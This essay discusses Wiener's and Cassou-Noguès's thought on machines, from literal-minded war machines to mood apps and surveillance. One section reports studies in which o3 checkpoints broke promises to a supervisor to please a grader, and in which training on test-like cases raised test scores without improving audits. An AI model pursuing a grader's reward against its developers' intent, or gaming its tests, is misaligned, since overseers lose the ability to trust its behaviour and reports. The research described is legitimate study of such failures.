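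Wiener thought it likely that learning machines would some day decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. They could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably leave nobody alive. They would have to train on war games, as staff officers do, and the rules for winning such games are always out of date. Nobody could correct them, since no one had experienced a war in which both sides used atomic weapons. If the rules differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might sacrifice national survival to win "a nominal victory on points".

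Suppose each side has ten cities and the rules award a point for every enemy city destroyed. One plan destroys six enemy cities and loses two of one's own. Another destroys all ten and loses all ten. The machine chooses the second plan, by ten points to six, without any hostility. Wiener's remedy was to include survival in the definition of victory. If each lost city subtracts a point, the first plan scores four and the second scores zero. But the new rules still ignore famine, fallout and countries not involved, and whoever writes them has to think of all this beforehand.

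Wiener observes that in ordinary life people don't think of everything beforehand. They take a step towards what they want, look at the result and turn back if they dislike it, so they are part of the feedback loop. If the feedback is inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, people lose the chance to find out what they forgot to ask for. Wiener would have hated to ride in the first automatically steered car unless it had a handle for taking over. He also thought "failsafe" devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, were useful only against dangers already recognised.

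There was little evidence that anyone was building Wiener's war machine. He wrote only that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States and Russia were toying with the idea.

The 1960 article also makes an argument about slavery. A slave owner wants his slave to be both clever enough to help and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters. The machine in the war game does harm by obeying its rules, whereas the Greek slave stops obeying. Wiener moves between these fears without saying that they call for different precautions. Better instructions might help with a machine that follows them literally, but not with one that has stopped following them.

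### Governing by machine

Both arguments treat the owner of the machine as its victim. Wiener discussed the opposite case in 1950, when he replied to Dominique Dubarle, a French Dominican friar and logician who had reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. Dubarle imagined a "machine à gouverner", a governing machine that would collect information about production and markets, combine it with the average psychology of the population, and calculate what would probably happen and which decision would be best. The activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted his review in *Règne machinal* (2021).

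Dubarle thought of politics as a game in von Neumann's sense, but one with incomplete rules and many players. A state with a governing machine would be the best-informed player in every game. By playing well, it could make everyone else choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, without using violence.

Dubarle did not expect the machine soon. The rules of human affairs change while people are playing, partly because the players react to the results. The Gallup polls had just failed to predict Truman's re-election. As far as he could judge, people would be predictable enough only if most of them were unaware of what was going on, so that skilled players could exploit them, or if they willingly handed the game over to a few leaders.

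Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, points out how early this was. *Cybernetics* had been out for about two months, and hardly any machine could yet be called a computer. He also shows that the idea later developed oddly in France. It lost its nightmarish side, and a machine for the rational management of organisations became one of the main French definitions of a computer.

Wiener quoted Dubarle at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* but saw a different danger. He feared that a person or a group would use governing machines to control everybody else, or that leaders would adopt political methods as narrow as if a machine had designed them. He thought the machine was much too crude to take power by itself. His point connects with Dubarle's two conditions, which both describe something that people do to other people before any machine can work.

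In *God & Golem, Inc.*, Wiener described the "gadget worshiper", a manager or engineer who is impatient with human unreliability and delighted to find a subordinate that never talks back. He suspected that such people also want to escape responsibility. Shipwrecked sailors draw lots to decide whom to eat, and armies mix blank cartridges with a firing squad's live ones, for the same reason. A machine that nobody fully understands but everybody considers objective can likewise let an official avoid responsibility for starting an atomic war.

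Readers disagree about whether Wiener was a utopian, as the sociologist Philippe Breton's account of a "utopia of communication" suggests. Agathe Martin argues in *Norbert Wiener : une pensée pragmatique des technologies en société* (2014) that he set out a choice between two uses of the new technology, rather than an ideal society or its opposite. In one, information moves freely through a society with little hierarchy, while in the other, business and the military control information. He wrote little about the first because he thought the second far more likely.

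The letter to Reuther supports Martin's description of Wiener as "pragmatic", since it is a practical proposal with a timetable and an offer of help. The word fits some of the rest less well. Martin herself finds pessimism throughout Wiener's writing and a degree of catastrophism, and she admits that he mostly invited others to ask questions that he answered only in part.

Daniel Nemenyi's *Radical Philosophy* article *Robot Makes Free* begins with Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot". In May 1950 Wiener gave a prologue to an MIT production of the play and showed the audience Palomilla, a motorised buggy that steered towards or away from a torch and repeatedly drove into the curtain. He told the audience that an aircraft factory of the future would need two dozen robots and one human "taping expert" to instruct the robots.

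For Nemenyi, the expert is the important figure. A robot is whatever moves without choosing its own ends, so the word describes a relation of power rather than a kind of hardware. A person who has given up choosing can also be a robot, and Wiener's subject was people who use other people as robots. This explains the title *The Human Use of Human Beings* better than any reading focused on machines, and it fits the reply to Dubarle. But Nemenyi goes too far in writing that Wiener's problem was never an autonomous machine enslaving humans. In the 1960 article, Wiener says that as machines become more efficient and work at a higher psychological level, the machine dominance that the novelist Samuel Butler foresaw comes nearer and nearer.

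### The wish argument in 2026

If the wish argument is right, a machine trained on a formal measure of success should follow that measure even where it departs from what the people training it want. Researchers can now test this, and two studies from 2026 bear on it. Neither is connected with Cassou-Noguès, whose book came out twelve years earlier.

Companies train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether this teaches a model to do what its developers intend or whatever it believes the grader rewards. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

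Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore set the grader's preferences against those of OpenAI's leadership. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other the preferences are reversed. They used training rather than the prompt because a capable model may recognise such information in a prompt as a test and act accordingly. They then gave both copies a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

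They ran this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. A late version did so 87% and 9% of the time. Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences in programming style as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. When the documents described conflicts between other parties, such as users and developers, the results changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared another model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version of it trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the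 original and 86 in the cheating version.

This looks much like a victory on points, but it differs from "The Monkey's Paw", where the father's wish didn't mention his son. Wiener blamed bad outcomes on incomplete communication between people and machines about the purpose. The late version of o3 had read documents about what OpenAI's leadership wanted, and it still mostly followed the grader. Stating the goal completely would not have been enough, because training had attached the model's behaviour to something else. However, the result applies to models without safety training, which the public does not use.

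In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of training on older versions of Anthropic's Claude models. They trained one model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Its misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test made of fictional dilemmas in which the model itself could misbehave, even though giving advice is quite different from facing such a dilemma. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how the model should act and why. Training directly on cases resembling the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits.

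The last of these results is another example of Wiener's literally granted wish, since the researchers trained for a score and got the score. The others count against his view that designers of a goal-seeking machine would have to foresee every step, because training on one kind of situation improved conduct in another that it had not covered. How far this goes is uncertain. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that pursues a grader's approval can also do well on a test of good behaviour. Researchers could investigate this by giving models trained like Kutasov's the two sets of invented documents and checking whether they still keep their promises when they believe the grader would prefer them not to.

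## The machine that watches us for our own good

### A speech for a dead man

In *Deep Matter*, written three years after his book on Wiener, Cassou-Noguès (2017) has the dead Wiener give a speech. The artist Grégory Chatonsky had asked for a text to accompany a work on 3D printing and grey goo, the imagined disaster in which tiny self-copying machines turn everything on Earth into more of themselves. Wiener apologises to his audience for being confused and explains that he was sharp when he was alive.

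This Wiener confesses that he was a monster, his father's creature, and that he wanted a creature of his own: a doll, a robot or a golem. He says he stole a guinea pig and cut it open alive, which is more than the real Wiener admitted in his autobiography. He adds that a nice thing about machines is that you can look inside their bellies.

He warns that machines with feedback have purposes, sometimes ones their builders cannot work out. Wartime pilots who lost control of their planes blamed gremlins, which he calls "the ghosts of feedback". He also warns that small mistakes add up in copying, because noise enters every message and every product. Any bottle copied often enough turns into a Coca-Cola bottle. In the end humans disappear and the machines keep making things out of the rubbish people left behind.

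Some of this is Wiener's own prose. The phrase "shipwrecked passengers on a doomed planet" comes from *The Human Use of Human Beings*, where Wiener adds that human decency need not vanish in a shipwreck. Cassou-Noguès leaves that out, so his Wiener is gloomier than the original. He also gives his Wiener a new idea, that humans are parasites on the machine. It might like to shake them off but perhaps needs them, as people need the bacteria in their stomachs. Five years later, Cassou-Noguès ended a book about digital technology with the same comparison, in his own voice.

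### Asking the phone

That book is *La Bienveillance des machines* (2022). Cassou-Noguès explains the pun in its title on his website, in *The Bene-Veillance of Machines*. A domestic robot that watches over a child or an old person collects data for the user's own good, though somebody may sell that data. He calls this benevolent surveillance "bene-veillance" and argues that it changes how people perceive themselves and the world. A short story precedes each of the six chapters, since he again uses fiction to do philosophy.

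The first story is about an uncle whom Cassou-Noguès had already described in an article, *The Syndrome of the Thermometer* (2016). The uncle stops in the street to look for thermometers in chemists' windows. He has one in every room and several in the garden, and leaves them behind in other people's houses. He fears being too hot, and reads the temperature to find out whether he is too hot. In the thermometer syndrome, a person uses a machine to find out something he would normally know from his own experience.

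Cassou-Noguès extends this to apps that use phone data to infer the owner's mood. People normally know whether they are happy. If they have to check a phone to find out, he argues, their whole "form of life" has changed. This is Wittgenstein's term for the shared habits that give words their meaning. He wonders whether people could some day need a device to check whether they are in pain, as they do now for a fever.

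An invented example shows how this could happen with very simple technology. Suppose a woman's phone gives her a mood score every evening. The score starts at 20, and the app adds 5 points for each hour she slept and 10 for each person she has been in touch with. Below 60, the screen shows "low mood". On Tuesday she has slept five hours, because of a party next door, and has spoken to one colleague, so her score is

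20 + (5 × 5) + (10 × 1) = 55.

Before she looked at the score on her phone, she would have said she was tired and rather enjoying the quiet. Now she searches the day for signs of sadness, finds a few, and cancels dinner with two friends. At midnight the score is still 55. If she had gone to dinner, it would have been 75. The reading appears to be right, but partly because she acted on it. On Wednesday she checks the phone before asking herself how she feels.

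The app has only counted hours and contacts, but she has accepted the resulting score as an answer to how she feels. Cassou-Noguès thinks such answers make the mind "flat". Freud distinguished the façade of a dream from the content hidden behind it, and a device that assigns one definite meaning to a mental state leaves only the façade. The woman may have wanted to be alone because she was angry with one of her friends, but the score can't show this.

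People let others tell them about their inner lives long before phones. Wiener deferred to his psychoanalyst over his memoir. Cassou-Noguès can reply that an analyst looks for further meanings, whereas the app gives only one. This reply strengthens his case, because the case no longer depends on the doubtful idea that people always know their own minds best.

Cassou-Noguès's worry is different from Wiener's. In the story of the monkey's paw, the father knows what he wants but gets something else. Cassou-Noguès would object to the mood app even if it did exactly what its designers and its owner intended, because the owner now uses it to find out what she feels. This is also a problem for Wiener's view, because he relied on people to notice a bad result and turn back. Someone who asks a machine whether she dislikes the result can no longer correct the machine in this way.

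### Clichés and zombies

The book's third chapter draws most on Wiener. Television used to make everyone look at the same thing at the same time, as when everyone in a bar turns towards the screen after a goal. Online, people watch different things at different times, yet their ideas still converge. Delannay explains that Cassou-Noguès uses Wiener's concept of the cliché to account for this.

For Wiener, a cliché is a message so probable in its context that it carries little information. Information theory gives a message of probability p an information content of −log₂ p bits. If half the people who comment on a birthday photograph write "Happy birthday!", the phrase carries 1 bit, while a comment that only one person in 1,024 would make carries 10 bits. Cassou-Noguès applies the concept of the cliché to what others call memes. He writes that they form a "common dream" rather than a public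 opinion, because nobody can separate their images from their words. They become obsessions, which are painful for people but benefit the network by keeping users on it longer.

Wiener's definition doesn't explain why clichés spread. In *Deep Matter* the cause is noise. Although noise makes a signal less predictable, a clerk who receives a garbled telegram fills the gaps with the most likely words, and after enough garbled copies only the most likely message remains. In the 2022 book, platforms spread clichés because the clichés are already popular. This explains their spread on the internet better, because copies there are practically perfect.

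Suppose the woman, at home on Tuesday, watches a popular video about self-care, then an advertisement for herbal tea. Cassou-Noguès would say she is working. He starts from a remark by Patrick Le Lay, the head of a French television channel, who said in substance that television is an industry whose product is "temps de cerveau disponible". In *Eye See ‘NK Sehr Forreye Ame*, a later essay with images by the artist Gwenola Wagon, he translates this as "disposable brain time". He prefers this term to "attention" because it refers to something that has to be manufactured. Programmes put viewers into a drowsy, suggestible state in which advertising works, and the channel sells that state. He compares viewers in this state to zombies in television series, who see the thing they want but are blind to their surroundings and their own survival. The woman lends her body and mind, unpaid, to a process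 that makes the tea more desirable and therefore more valuable.

This definition of work is too broad, since by the same reasoning a sheep works when it grows wool. But it leads to an argument about automation. Marx thought that complete automation would destroy capitalism because only human labour creates value. Cassou-Noguès imagines factories that run without workers while an army of zombies, perhaps on another continent, goes on watching advertisements to make people want the goods. In 2022 he thought that nobody could automate this job. If an ad blocker "watches" the advertisement while the woman does mathematics, nobody wants the tea any more than before. Wiener had hoped that automatic factories would give people more leisure, but in Cassou-Noguès's version people work during their leisure by watching advertisements.

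### Kind robots

The kindness of machines is easiest to see in companion robots, such as Paro, which is meant to help old people, and the humanoid Pepper. Cassou-Noguès compares a video about Pepper by its manufacturer, SoftBank, with Poe's poem about a raven that can only answer "Nevermore". Pepper's only job is its owner's well-being, and it has to watch the owner to do that job, so caring for the owner and collecting data are the same activity. Delannay objects that the book discusses the authority people give to machines but does not directly address responsibility. If the woman cancels dinner because of a score, is she less responsible for cancelling? Would the answer change if the app were free software that no company owned? Wiener had at least considered the first question, in the case of officials who hide behind a machine's decision.

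In the sixth chapter, Cassou-Noguès contrasts a handshake, in which each friend touches the other, with a tactile device used in some museums. The device lets visitors feel an antique vase without any risk of breaking it or cutting a finger on the chipped rim. He credits Wiener's information theory with making this one-way touch imaginable, and he calls the kind of surveillance that goes with it "synhaptic", from the Greek word for touch. He contrasts it with the panopticon, the prison Jeremy Bentham designed so that a guard in a central tower could watch every cell, which Michel Foucault used as a model of modern discipline. In synhaptic surveillance, an algorithm builds a profile of a woman from her phone's record of her sleep, a messaging service's record of her contacts and a shop's record of the tea she bought, without anyone looking at her. Being invisible would help her escape a guard,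 but to escape this system she would have to be a hacker who leaves no data.

The new element may be the assembly of fragments. It can't be one-way perception, because Bentham already meant to keep the prisoners from seeing the guard. The watched person also feels differently, which fits Cassou-Noguès's theme well. A prisoner behaves because a guard might be looking, whereas the woman thinks somebody is taking care of her.

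The book ends with Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in which machines evolve. Cassou-Noguès takes from Butler, whom Wiener had also cited, the idea that technology has no consciousness or intelligence but tends to spread with people's help. An ageing phone, for example, gives its owner all sorts of reasons to buy a new one. Cassou-Noguès says people must learn to turn technology off, "at least from time to time", because a climate catastrophe is approaching.

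### Images that burn energy

ChatGPT appeared a few months after the book. On 22 February 2023, Cassou-Noguès discussed it on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, together with fake news and bene-veillance, in an interview that his site lists as *ChatGPT and the Bene-veillance of Machines*. He then wrote *Les images pyromanes* (2025) with Wagon, which came out in English in April 2026 as *The Pyromaniac Images*. According to their own summary, the book follows two estate agents who manipulate reality with an image generator called the Platform, which hides a beast that needs electricity and available brain time.

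The title refers to "pyropictomania", their word for the pleasure people take in images of wasted energy. Their example is televised motor racing. They argue that the rivalry between the drivers is only a façade, and that viewers really enjoy the pointless burning of fuel. An AI image can likewise display the resources used to make it, when viewers marvel at how many prompts it must have taken. In a radio interview on RFI on 27 June 2025, listed as *AI generated images induce a new form of life*, Cassou-Noguès said that such images help people avoid the reality of the environmental crisis while contributing to it. He also examined their effect on viewers who don't know that a machine made them. Pyropictomania can't explain that effect, because someone who takes an image for a photograph isn't enjoying the electricity used to generate it. The authors also give no evidence that viewers who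 do know enjoy the waste.

The essay with the strange title gives his views on text most fully. It mentions the Christmas season and lists the English edition of the book as due in 2026, so he probably finished it around the end of 2025. In it he compares writing to running. Both take regular practice, and in both the mind can be absent while the body continues, which lets something unplanned happen. Typing a prompt, by contrast, means calculating how to get a result. He argues that if everybody wrote by prompting, people would eventually be able to answer an AI's text only by using the AI again, and would lose the ability to react.

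This makes him doubt his 2022 argument. A machine that decides whether its owner should comment "Wow" or "Boo" on a video automates the reaction that made zombie work valuable. By Marx's reasoning, capitalism could then collapse after all.

Cassou-Noguès also reports two informal tests. In one of his courses, half the students wrote with AI and half without, and the class graded the texts blind. He says the AI texts were easy to recognise, but gives no figures. When the students read an AI text about environmental ethics, nobody noticed that it listed the dangers to humans without mentioning that humans had caused them, until one student pointed it out. This is better evidence for his concern about influence than the claim about recognition, because the readers knew a machine had written the text and most still missed the omission.

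For the other test, he gave ChatGPT the essay's title, a phonetic spelling of "I sink therefore I am", and expected it to fail. It identified the joke on Descartes and missed only the pun on how a Frenchman pronounces "think". He admits this, and also that he wrote the essay in French and had an AI translate it.

He does not mention Wiener in the essay, nor do his site's summaries of the book and the RFI interview. This is surprising, because a language model is trained to predict likely next words, and Wiener's definition of the cliché would have been an obvious place to start.

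### Whether the machine has to be right

Delannay reports two factual claims from the 2022 book: that no machine can decode a brain and all the complexity of its thoughts, and that machines only apply calculations to data and do not think.

The first is still true as worded, though researchers have decoded a good deal. Jerry Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, had volunteers listen to stories in a scanner for 16 hours each. Their decoder could then produce the gist of a new story from the same person's brain activity. It did much worse when volunteers resisted by silently naming animals or telling themselves another story. Erin Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, worked with paralysed people who had electrodes in the brain. They decoded sentences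 that participants only imagined saying, drawn from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with up to 74% accuracy. The decoder also picked up some numbers when participants counted shapes on a screen, although nobody had asked them to say the numbers inwardly. The researchers therefore tested, as a safeguard, a password that the user must think before decoding starts.

A machine can now read some of a person's silent words, given an implant and training on that person. It cannot read a whole mind, and a mood app does not read thoughts at all.

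The second claim is true but settles little. Samuel's checkers program and OpenAI's o3 only calculate, yet the program beat Samuel and o3 sided with its grader. Whether such calculation amounts to thinking is a philosophical question, and pointing out that it is calculation doesn't answer it.

Cassou-Noguès had faced a similar difficulty before. In his book *Lire le cerveau* ("Reading the Brain", 2012), he discussed the philosopher Herbert Feigl's "autocerebroscope", an imaginary machine that shows people their own brain activity as it happens. If someone has toothache but the screen shows no matching event, it is unclear whether the machine or the person is wrong. In a review, *L'esprit humain est-il soluble dans la science ?*, Glon (2012) objected that Cassou-Noguès was attacking the theory that each type of mental state is identical with one type of brain state, which philosophers reasonably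 regarded as obsolete. She argued that this was the wrong theory to attack if he wanted to show that neuroscience can never reach thought. She also asked whose fantasy the brain-reading machine was.

Her objection is weaker against the thermometer syndrome, which depends on neither of the claims that Delannay reports. The announcement of a talk Cassou-Noguès gave in California, UCSB IHC's *Reading the Brain* (2016), refers to machines for reading thoughts, "real or fictitious". One of them was a cabin that the writer Jean-Philippe Toussaint exhibited at the Louvre. A visitor would sit inside with electrodes on his head and read a novel while a screen showed the images in his mind. Cassou-Noguès asked why anyone would want to try it, since people already see the images in their own minds. The question still applies if the cabin is a fake. The uncle's thermometer accurately measures the air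 temperature without thinking or decoding anything.

Accuracy matters when judging whether people are wrong to trust the machine. A diabetic who feels well is sensible to believe a blood-sugar meter. People can also misjudge a mood that has lasted for weeks, so a good app might help them. But it is hard to see how a device could be right about a toothache and the sufferer wrong. Cassou-Noguès's argument is therefore stronger for sensations than for the long-lasting moods that the apps claim to measure.

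His argument does need evidence that people defer to the machine, and one experiment helps supply it. In *Cognitive effects of false heart-rate feedback*, Stuart Valins (1966) showed male students photographs of women while playing prerecorded sounds that they believed were their own heartbeats. The students gave higher ratings to the women whose photographs had appeared when the false heartbeat changed.
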